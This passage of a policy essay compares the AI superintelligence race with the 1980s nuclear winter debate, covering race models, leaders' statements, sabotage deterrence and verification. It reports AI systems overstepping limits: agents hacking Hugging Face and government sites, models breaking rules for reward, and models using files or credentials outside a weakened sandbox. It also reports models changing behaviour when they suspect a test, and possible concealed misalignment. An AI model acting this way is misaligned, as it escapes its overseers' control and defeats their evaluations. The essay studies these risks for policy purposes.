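The evidence on that question is indirect. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, cite a 2023 survey in which 40 per cent of AI researchers saw at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. They also point to AI systems that knowingly break rules in pursuit of reward, and cite reports on how OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face in 2026. According to Görgen (2026), in *The AI "owners" are in and out of control*, OpenAI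 later confirmed that its agents had also accessed websites of two American government bodies. These agents were far short of superintelligence, but the incidents make it more plausible that a developer in a hurry could lose control of a more capable system.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares go much further in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They think the title is literally true of any superintelligence built with methods like today's. If they are right, the race hardly matters to the argument, because everyone would die even if the winner took its time.

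Katzke and Futerman describe two other dangers of racing, and neither is a shared catastrophe in Sagan's sense. A rival that expected to end up at another country's mercy might attack that country's data centres before the project succeeded. This harm is more like retaliation, since it depends on what the rival does. And if the builders did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have enough power to overthrow their own government. American democracy could then end even if the United States won the race and the AI followed its instructions.

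### Could rivals trust each other?

Katzke and Futerman think superintelligence presents states with a trust dilemma, in which each state would rather hold back if the other does, and races only if it expects the other to race. People who think a race is inevitable often have the prisoner's dilemma in mind, in which each side does better by cheating whatever the other does, so both cheat and end up worse off than if neither had.

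They illustrate this with made-up payoffs. Each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. If a state thinks its rival will hold back with probability *p*, holding back is worth 10*p* on average and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*. So holding back is better whenever *p* is above 1/9. With payoffs like these, inspections could be far from perfect and still support an agreement. But if mutual restraint were worth only 3, holding back would be better only when *p* was above 1/2.

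Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, built a model in which the stakes can vary. One state is ahead, the other is behind, and each chooses to race or to pause. Racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, a figure they base on surveys of researchers. What happens depends largely on how bad each government thinks a catastrophe would be, compared with how good it would be to win safely:

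- **Both pause.** They fear the catastrophe so much that neither would race, even if the other did.
- **Both race.** They fear the rival's victory more, especially when the two are almost level.
- **Either could happen.** Both would prefer a joint pause, but each worries that the other will cheat.
- **Only the leader pauses.** The state that is behind sees a chance to overtake and keeps going.

Sagan thought a first strike would be irrational whatever the victim did, which corresponds to the case where both sides pause. Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma is a weaker claim, because under it a government has no reason to hold back once it is sure that its rival is racing.

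Roussel and colleagues think the room for a stable pause is small but growing, because experts and the public have become more worried. In their model, there is also more room for a pause when the winner's advantage is smaller or when it is uncertain how much capability superintelligence would take. The model assumes that governments act on their beliefs about the danger, so a real danger would not restrain leaders who dismissed it.

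### The case for racing

Others argue that losing the race to a rival is the greater danger. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in 2024 that countries that have superintelligence would "wield complete dominance over those who don't". He feared that a dictatorship could use superintelligence to stay in power permanently. He also thought a large American lead would help with safety, because the United States could "cash in" part of that lead by slowing down at the critical time. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, called that year for a coalition of democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

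This view does not require ignoring the risk of losing control. Suppose, as Katzke and Futerman themselves do, that the United States sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if the United States holds back. Suppose also that it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. A government that cares only about its own survival will then build the system. An agreement could change that decision only if it brought the chance of China building one below 10 per cent.

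People have disagreed about whether risking catastrophe is worse than losing to a rival. The physicist Arthur Compton recalled scientists' fear that the first atomic test might destroy the atmosphere, and he thought it better to accept Nazi slavery than to take that chance. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) cite the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" as an example of the opposite attitude. They warn that officials who think this way might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind.

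I think the hardest point for advocates of restraint is that holding back helps only if it makes the catastrophe less likely.

If China would build an equally dangerous system a year later, an American pause would give up the advantage of building it first without removing the danger. A leader in 1983 who expected cities to burn anyway would have been in much the same position.

A lead large enough to let the United States slow down and work on safety might also be large enough to provoke an attack. Katzke and Futerman argue that China would tolerate an American project only if it did not know about the project or thought it could still win. Hiding such a project would be very hard, and if China thought it could win, the race would be too close for either side to slow down.

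Rendall and colleagues also doubt that China is racing to superintelligence. They see less secrecy than in the nuclear arms race, and note that much of the lobbying about a Chinese threat comes from the American technology industry. If they are right, the case for racing is much weaker, though American racing could still push China to join in. But the evidence is mixed. Supporters of racing point to the Chinese company Alibaba, whose chief executive announced a plan for superintelligence in 2025 with more than $53 billion of investment. This is a company's plan, but the Chinese government could adopt it.

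### Sabotage and slow disruption

Two other ideas sound similar to the shared-catastrophe argument. The first is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, a form of deterrence that Hendrycks and colleagues propose and name after mutual assured destruction. A state that tried to dominate the others through AI would expect them to sabotage its project. Rivals might secretly degrade the system's training or, in the extreme case, attack the data centres. Hendrycks and colleagues think something like this already exists. To keep it stable, they want governments to spell out how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities and make those centres more transparent to rivals.

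In this scheme the harm comes from the rival, as it does with nuclear retaliation. A government that trusted its defences against sabotage, or doubted that its rival would attempt it, would have no reason to stop unless the shared-catastrophe argument is right. The two ideas overlap, because Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to fear both controlled and uncontrolled AI, and count both fears as motives for sabotage.

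Sabotage also has to work before the AI is ready, whereas nuclear retaliation can come after an attack. Rendall and colleagues are unsure whether cyberattacks would be enough, and find it hard to imagine a nuclear power going to war over a rival's apparently harmless research. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the threat of such attacks will prevent a race, but Katzke and Futerman count the attacks among the dangers of a race.

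The other idea compares AI to nuclear winter itself. In May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. About a year later, *Today's AI Threat*, an article from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford, objected that the statement encouraged all-or-nothing thinking. The article compared AI to the "uncertain and complex cascades" of a nuclear winter, in which damage to one system spreads to others. Its examples were disinformation, political polarisation and fake media, all of which were already doing harm.

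That comparison is about how damage spreads through connected systems. Such damage can happen without anyone winning a race, so the comparison gives a government no particular reason to avoid finishing first.

### What governments have said

On 16 November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战*, an essay on the global governance of AI by an author writing as Qing Yuan (青原, 2026). Qing Yuan warned that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that during an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect and could even threaten human survival. Qing Yuan added that no single country could cope with such risks alone.

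According to *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

The essay makes an important part of the shared-catastrophe argument, that the harm would cross borders. It does not say that racing makes loss of control more likely or that the winner would also suffer, and it does not call for anyone to slow down. The warning is one sentence in a long list that also covers deepfakes and attacks on power grids. Qing Yuan then criticises unilateral export controls, praises a new AI organisation based in Shanghai, and recommends starting with less sensitive subjects such as disaster relief. Weinberger and Soviet officials had also used nuclear winter to support policies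 their governments already favoured.

President Trump has mostly said the opposite of the shared-catastrophe argument. Rendall and colleagues quote his slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" In September 2026 he dismissed safety concerns, according to TechSpot's *Trump calls AI safety concerns a "hoax"* (2026). On 22 September he told the United Nations that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, as reported in Slashdot's *Trump Denounces Attempts to Control AI, Wants It Renamed 'Super Intelligence'* (2026).

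He sounded less certain two months later. On 20 November, the day after meeting President Xi Jinping in Shenzhen, he said of superintelligence that "it may be too super", and that the two countries would agree on "some joint guardrails". He was at least admitting that the technology could be too powerful, but it is hard to know what he meant by "superintelligence". *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN* (Stan, 2026) reports that he had announced at the UN that American documents would call all AI "super intelligence". *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (BigGo Finance, 2026) adds that he and Xi discussed superintelligence in Shenzhen without defining it.

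Xi has spoken more consistently about control. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that he said in Washington that September that AI must always remain "under human control", and that he repeated the point in Shenzhen, where Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation. A country can seek to keep AI under control and still try to build it first, so neither leader has made a statement about superintelligence comparable to the Geneva sentence.

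Some members of Congress have taken loss of control more seriously. Representative Brad Sherman held up Yudkowsky and Soares's book in Congress in January 2026, according to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a post by Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) on the book's first anniversary. In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which would require developers to put advanced AI through a federal programme that tests for loss of control and other dangers. The bill would bind American developers but not Chinese ones, so it addresses the danger from a country's own AI but not the fear of falling behind.

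### What governments and companies have done

Conduct has changed much less. At their September summit, Trump and Xi agreed to set up a channel for talks on AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). The channel lets the two governments discuss a shared danger, but it does not limit what either may build. In November they also agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, the American treasury secretary said in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). That agreement concerns how armed forces use AI, so a state could keep it while racing to superintelligence.

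The United States repeatedly loosened its limits on selling advanced chips to China, which Rendall and colleagues take as a sign that it was not consistently racing. It then tightened the limits just before the Shenzhen meeting. Neither change suggests that the US government expects an AI race to ruin the winner.

Companies have gone further than governments, at least by their own account. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei announced a precautionary slowdown at Anthropic, and Sam Altman said OpenAI was also holding back. Altman wrote that no amount of American competitive pressure "should justify recklessness". Amodei still warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead, so fear of losing the race will probably limit how long such a slowdown lasts.

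On 29 September, Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. Görgen points out that it leaves audits to the companies' own boards and gives no public authority the power to receive reports or impose sanctions. A company could race again without breaking any law.

Some Chinese developers are openly pursuing the kind of rapid self-improvement that the *Qiushi* essay warned about. Zhipu, one of the country's leading AI companies, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", according to jacquesthibs.

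## Where the comparison with AI fails and where it holds

A company like Zhipu tries to build self-training AI because it expects to gain from it, and it may be right. The attacker in Sagan's argument had no prospect of gaining from a nuclear strike, so the argument is weaker when applied to AI, though perhaps by less than it first appears.

### What the winner gets

When everything goes to plan, the winner of an AI race does very well, whereas a large nuclear first strike would ruin even a successful attacker if Sagan was right about the smoke.

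| | If the plan works | If the plan fails |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Large first strike | The victim cannot retaliate, but cold and hunger ruin the attacker | The victim retaliates, and the attacker loses its cities as well as its harvest |
| Finishing first in an AI race | The builder controls the system and gains a large advantage over its rival | The builder loses control, and the system ruins both countries |

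Roussel and colleagues allow for this in their model by setting the value of a safe win at 1 and measuring the cost of a catastrophe, C, against it. Suppose, more simply than they do, that a country that races is sure to finish first and that holding back is worth nothing. With their 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, the average value of racing is

> (0.85 × 1) − (0.15 × C)

This is positive as long as C is below about 5.7. A government would therefore race if it thought a catastrophe was five times as bad as victory was good, but not if it thought a catastrophe was six times as bad. The first term is zero for Sagan's attacker because no outcome is a safe win, so the attack is a mistake however small C is.

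Most people would presumably put C for human extinction well above six. But a leader who thought the risk was 1 per cent instead of 15 would race unless C was above 99, and there is no agreed way to show him that his estimate is wrong.

The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, has published a bleaker version of this reasoning. It describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that the technology is unsafe, but each fears the other getting it first even more. The argument is that ignoring the risk is rational because everyone shares the risk of extinction while only one country gets the prize. But a country that is wiped out is no better off if its rival is wiped out too, so the conclusion also depends on assuming that the rival would build the system anyway and that losing to it means "guaranteed defeat and the loss of sovereignty".

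Losing an AI race may not be that bad for a country with nuclear weapons. Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani of the Carnegie Endowment make this case in a podcast interview published by 80000_Hours (2026), *Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani on how AI won’t end nuclear deterrence*. They point out that the American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States cannot force Russia to give up anything it cares about enough to risk nuclear war over. To change that, an AI leader would have to find every Russian submarine at the same moment, and one submarine might carry as many as 200 warheads. Even a strike that destroyed 95 per cent of the arsenal would leave enough for devastating retaliation, and nobody can test such a strike in advance. Winter-Levy and Lalwani accept, however, that very fast progress in AI could leave a country vulnerable until it adapted.

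If they are right, winning the race would bring less than its supporters suppose, but the danger may be just as large. The threat of losing its cities restrains a government, but an AI system outside anyone's control might have nothing that a missile could threaten.

Sagan's attacker was also gambling, in a sense, because the climate models might have been wrong. He could escape ruin only if they were, and he could not change that. A government in an AI race can tell itself that its engineers will improve the odds by working harder, which probably makes the gamble more tempting.

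### Owning, building and fighting

The Geneva sentence ruled out only fighting a nuclear war. Reagan and Gorbachev could keep their weapons because a warhead can sit in a silo for decades without hurting anyone, barring accidents, and this made the sentence easy to sign.

Having a superintelligence may be harder to separate from using it. Developers find out what a system can do by training and running it, and a system capable of escaping their control might do so before they sold it to anyone. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) rates catastrophic harm as less likely through customers' use of its models than through its own internal use. A promise not to release dangerous systems would therefore leave out internal use, the more worrying route to harm.

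An agreement on AI would have to restrict what developers build. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and strong public support. Roussel and colleagues, two of whom work for the institute, cite its polling, in which 64 per cent of Americans thought that nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe. A Reuters/Ipsos poll supported the finding.

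The comparison with Geneva makes the institute's proposal look easier to adopt than it would be. Reagan and Gorbachev did not have to stop doing anything when they signed their statement, whereas a government that accepted the proposal might have to halt work at its most valuable companies and would have to decide when a consensus existed.

But Sagan thought that owning nuclear weapons was dangerous too. He wanted deep cuts because arsenals above the climatic threshold, in what he called the "Doomsday Zone", could cause the catastrophe by accident. The argument about superintelligence is closer to that proposal than to the Geneva sentence. This is a good answer to the objection that the comparison makes no sense, but it is not very encouraging, because the two governments signed the sentence and did not follow Sagan's timetable for cuts.

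Governments might also keep the AI systems they have and forbid one particular step, such as letting AI systems design their successors with little human involvement. Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, an article for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, considers automated research that speeds up further progress as a possible red line, but finds even this "quite fuzzy and continuous". Companies already use AI in their research, so someone would have to decide how much was too much.

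### What researchers could measure

Sagan admitted that nobody could test the long-term consequences of a nuclear war by experiment, "at least not more than once". He did have evidence about separate steps in the process. Bombing had set Hamburg and Hiroshima on fire, and slight cooling after the eruption of Tambora had damaged harvests.

Sagan could also explain why the superpowers had exploded hundreds of megatons in the atmosphere before the test ban of 1963 with no detectable effect on the climate. He pointed out that they had spread the tests over many years and held them over desert scrub, coral atolls and tundra, so the explosions set no fires. His theory predicted an effect on the climate only when many fires burned at once.

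Anyone with a climate model could run it with the same amount of smoke, as Alexandrov did in Moscow. Sagan counted half a dozen confirming calculations by the end of 1983. They were not fully independent, but a Soviet official who distrusted Sagan could at least ask a Soviet scientist to repeat the work.

Evidence about superintelligence has to come from much weaker systems. In November 2026 Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos 5.2, its most capable model, and rated the risk of unsafe behaviour in high-stakes settings as low. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes one set of tests in which Anthropic weakened a sandbox, a closed-off computer environment, and checked whether the model would use files or credentials from outside it. Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1 per cent of scenarios, compared with 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5,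 another recent model, and 39 per cent for the earlier Mythos 5.

An optimist and a pessimist could accept the same figures and still disagree. The optimist would say that a more capable model broke out far less often than its predecessor, so developers can evidently train this behaviour away. The pessimist would say that 3.1 per cent is still about one scenario in 32, and that Anthropic made these scenarios, so they may not include the situations that matter.

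It is also unclear whether the model behaved normally. Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, according to Pogorelec, and Anthropic acknowledged this makes its behaviour in the real world harder to predict.

Anthropic also looked for awareness of the test in the models' internal states. For each transcript of an automated audit, an investigator used tools that read those states, and a judge then gave a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that awareness of the test had shaped a real choice the model made. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5.

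The blogger cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, objects that Anthropic says almost nothing about how a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior, not even whether the behavior gets better or worse. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, the tests make it look safer than it is. But it might instead break rules more freely because it thinks nothing is at stake, which would make it look more dangerous than it is. Nuclear winter researchers never had this problem, because observing smoke does not change how it rises.

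The word "low" also depends on a good deal of judgment. In its August report on Mythos 5 and a second model, Anthropic argued that its models probably had no strong hidden abilities and that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, the latter partly because of its experience with earlier models. These are sensible reasons to trust a model somewhat more capable than the last one, but they would be much weaker for a superintelligence, which could be very good at hiding things and might have little in common with its predecessors. Anthropic lists the possibility that abilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the report's limitations.

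Someone can accept the rating that Mythos 5.2 is safe enough to sell and still expect the same methods to fail on a superintelligence, while someone else can take the rating as a sign that developers are keeping up. More tests on Mythos 5.2 would not settle which of them is right.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". The company attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents involving models in cybersecurity evaluations. These incidents occurred outside the planned measurements.

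Critics also disagree with Anthropic about other risks. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the new model's safety documents, uses the heading "We Are Being Gaslit Here" for its section on a separate autonomy risk.

The evidence on superintelligence itself comes mainly from surveys. To justify their 15 per cent figure, Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, in which between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a 10 per cent chance of a disaster on that scale. Median estimates for human extinction are nearer 5 per cent. These are informed opinions, but a sceptical government cannot check them the way it can check a climate model, by running it again.

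Still, the lack of a direct test is not a good reason to dismiss the AI argument. Nuclear winter could not be tested directly either, and the case for it was worth taking seriously in 1983, even though researchers continue to disagree about the soot.

AI researchers have an advantage in that they can test real systems at each stage of development, whereas nuclear winter researchers could not burn increasingly large cities to measure how high the smoke rose. If dangerous behaviour appears gradually, tests on weaker AI systems should give some warning, but they may give none if it appears only once a system can conceal it. Rendall and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether people would probably detect a misaligned AI before it took control.

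### No number for dangerous AI

Sagan thought the total number of strategic warheads was the best readily available measure of the danger to the climate, though he knew there were others. Which superpower was ahead depended on whether one compared warheads, total explosive power, or the weight that missiles could carry, but officials could at least quantify all three.

AI "escapes easy counting", as Rendall and colleagues put it, and tests of what it can do are imprecise and often wrong. They worry that two governments could look at the same systems, reach opposite conclusions about who was stronger, and go to war, each expecting to win.

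Computing power is probably the closest equivalent to a warhead count, since chips are physical objects. But better algorithms get more out of the same chips, whereas a warhead does not become more powerful in storage. A limit on computing power that is safe this year might therefore be far too high in five years. Rendall and colleagues expect that in the long run people will be able to build superintelligence on widely accessible hardware.

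Companies have tried to define thresholds by what a model can do. Anthropic has one threshold for a model that could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, and a higher one for a model that could replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. In September Anthropic judged, "with some uncertainty", that Mythos 5.1 had reached the first threshold but not the second.

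These distinctions are useful, but they concern particular weapons rather than superintelligence, and the company can revise them. The August report lists updated thresholds for novel biological and chemical weapons and for the automation of AI research. There may have been good reasons for both changes, but a rival government would want a say before anyone revised a threshold it was relying on.

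Delaney points out that a country could exploit the lack of a clear line by adding computing power and enlarging its training runs gradually, so that its rival never saw an obvious moment to object. A nuclear strike, by contrast, is a single event that nobody could mistake for routine activity.

He also gives the counterargument that a vague line can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its jets would have to do before a NATO country shot it down, so it is more careful. That seems right about threats, but it helps less with an agreement, because each side needs to be able to say what the other has done wrong.

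The nuclear threshold was not very sharp either, and the treaties that reduced the arsenals were not based on it. START's limit of 6,000 warheads was arbitrary, but it was useful because inspectors could check it. Governments could choose an equally arbitrary limit for AI, but they would have to keep negotiating lower limits as algorithms improved.

### What already held each side back

The threat of retaliation had already convinced Brezhnev and Reagan that nobody could win a nuclear war, so research on nuclear winter could add little. If the Los Alamos fire simulations had appeared in 1984 and shown no nuclear winter, Reagan and Gorbachev would probably still have jointly declared that a nuclear war cannot be won.

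The argument about loss of control would have to persuade policymakers with much less support from other arguments. Everyone at Geneva had seen photographs of Hiroshima, but policymakers have no experience of superintelligent AI, and Rendall and colleagues think they are likely to dismiss it as science fiction.

The closest candidate for an AI equivalent of mutual assured destruction is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, under which states would sabotage a rival's bid for dominance. Delaney breaks the prediction that this will happen into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives his own probability for each, assuming that the claims before it are true:

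1. China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence (about 70 per cent).
2. China will then carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months (about 60 per cent).
3. The United States will back down rather than risk a world war (about 60 per cent).

The product of these is about 25 per cent. The numbers are one analyst's guesses, but it would be hard to argue that they should all be close to 100. China might doubt that current methods lead to superintelligence, expect to catch up by copying, or fear American retaliation. The United States might think that China was bluffing, or move its projects into hardened underground sites.

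Mutual assured destruction was much more solid than this by the 1980s because it rested on submarines already at sea, whatever anyone thought of the theory.

Enforcing the AI version could also lead to nuclear war. Delaney lists possible attacks ranging from hacking a training run to exploding nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics across the continent. He writes that avoiding escalation should come first if a nuclear winter would be bad enough and sabotage made one likely enough.

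Evidence about nuclear winter could not change very much, because leaders were already convinced that they could not win a nuclear war. AI has no settled deterrent, and many leaders are not convinced that an AI race cannot be won, so good evidence might change what they do. Beliefs about strategy can also shift quickly. Delaney notes that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in the 1930s.

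### Who has to agree, and who can check

In 1983 two governments owned nearly all the world's nuclear weapons, and satellites could observe much of what they did. Sagan wrote of general agreement, with a few exceptions, that the two sides could verify at least the early and middle stages of disarmament. A country could not easily move its missiles or deploy a new arsenal in secret.

He was much less hopeful about verifying software. Discussing a treaty against aiming missiles at cities, he remarked that people who doubted whether satellites could check limits on missiles ten metres long could hardly trust a treaty about what was in a microchip one millimetre long. The same problem applies to AI, because most of what matters about an AI system is in the microchip.

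Disarmament also involves objects that a country can give up, whereas a developer who handed over an AI model could keep a copy. Under one plan that Sagan discussed, both sides would give the fission triggers from their warheads to a joint authority, which would use them up in nuclear power plants.

Companies complicate the comparison further because they make money at every step. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model offered with different safeguards under two names. It reports that, before release, the model solved two open problems in the physics of black holes and formalised the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Anthropic charges less for it than for the previous version, at $8 per million tokens (small pieces of text) that customers put in and $40 per million that they get out. A government that stopped such work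 would give up real benefits to avoid a harm that nobody has yet seen.

Arms manufacturers profited from the nuclear race too, but their customers were governments, which could stop buying. Unlike AI, nuclear weapons had no use in people's everyday work.

Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on artificial general intelligence in 37 countries, some of them run by people who dismissed safety concerns. They mention the "unilateralist's curse", which arises when many groups each decide whether a system is safe to build. If one group wrongly judges it safe, that is enough to cause a catastrophe, even if every other group holds back. The more groups there are, the more likely one of them is to make this mistake.

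There are far fewer groups at the frontier, however. Roussel and colleagues model the race with only two states because so much of the necessary computing power and talent is in two countries. Taiwan makes a large share of the world's advanced chips. Delaney describes computing power as very centralised at present, and expects the American government to get more involved if China starts attacking AI projects. The nuclear case also involved more than two governments, since Sagan's cuts would eventually have needed Britain, France and China to join.

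Inspectors could therefore begin with the hardware. Large data centres are hard to hide, and inspectors should be able to count the chips in them. They would find it harder to tell whether those chips are training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. A government might cheat by building underground or spreading the work across many smaller sites. Rendall and colleagues suggest that AI could help monitor arms control agreements, though each side would then have to trust the AI.

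Openness also conflicts with security. Delaney suggests that people who favour deterrence by sabotage might want developers to stop short of the highest level of cybersecurity, so that rivals can see what is going on. The same weakness would let rivals or criminals steal the model.

Under the payoffs that Katzke and Futerman use, imperfect inspection seems good enough, and for nuclear weapons it often was. A country that hid 50 warheads from inspectors gained very little, because the other side could still retaliate. With AI, one hidden project might decide the race or cause a loss of control that affects everyone. A treaty on superintelligence might therefore need better inspections than the nuclear treaties had, even though AI projects are harder to inspect than nuclear weapons.

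This is probably the most serious practical objection to the comparison. Research on verification could reduce the problem, and governments can fund it before they agree on anything else. Delaney therefore recommends it, whether or not one wants a system of mutual sabotage.

### What carries over

The way the scientists worked may be the most useful thing to copy from the nuclear case. In 1983 American and Soviet scientists met to discuss the same calculations while their governments were barely speaking. Sagan thanked four Soviet colleagues, Alexandrov, Chazov, Golitsyn and Velikhov, for organising "independent confirmations" of the danger.

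That description was generous, but the confirmations still had some value because each government could hear the result from its own scientists. American and Chinese researchers could do something similar with AI by agreeing on a set of tests, running them on their own countries' models and comparing the results. Anthropic's sandbox scenarios, or something like them, would be a reasonable start. The results could persuade a rival government only if people it trusted could repeat the tests.

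Joint work of this kind might succeed even if limits on AI do not. Rendall and colleagues argue that it would raise the chance that whoever builds superintelligence first knows how to align it with human aims. Neither country would have to let inspectors into its data centres. But some safety research also makes models more useful, so each side would worry about helping the other catch up. A race would make cooperation harder still, because it encourages secrecy.

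The nuclear case also shows that governments can use such results to argue for their own side. Washington used nuclear winter to defend SDI, and Moscow used it to criticize American weapons. People are already using the danger of uncontrolled AI in the same way. Aschenbrenner treated it as a reason for the United States to build a bigger lead, and the *Qiushi* essay paired its warning with a complaint about export controls.

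Delaney's article shows how easily this can happen even without bad faith. He derives two opposite sets of recommendations from one analysis. The first, for readers who prefer a system of mutual sabotage, is to put data centres in remote places and make China more aware of the risks of racing. The second, for readers who want the United States to race, is to harden the data centres and threaten severe retaliation. The choice between them depends on how bad readers think a nuclear war would be, how hard they think it is to align AI, and what they think of a future shared with China. Rueter and Kalil found much the same in the nuclear debate.

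Sagan thought that policymakers had a particular reason to resist his findings. If nuclear war could end civilisation, people might take this as "a retroactive rebuke" to everyone responsible for the arms race. The people who run AI companies, and the officials who have urged them to go faster, are in a similar position. They can accept that the danger is real much more easily if that conclusion supports what they were already doing.
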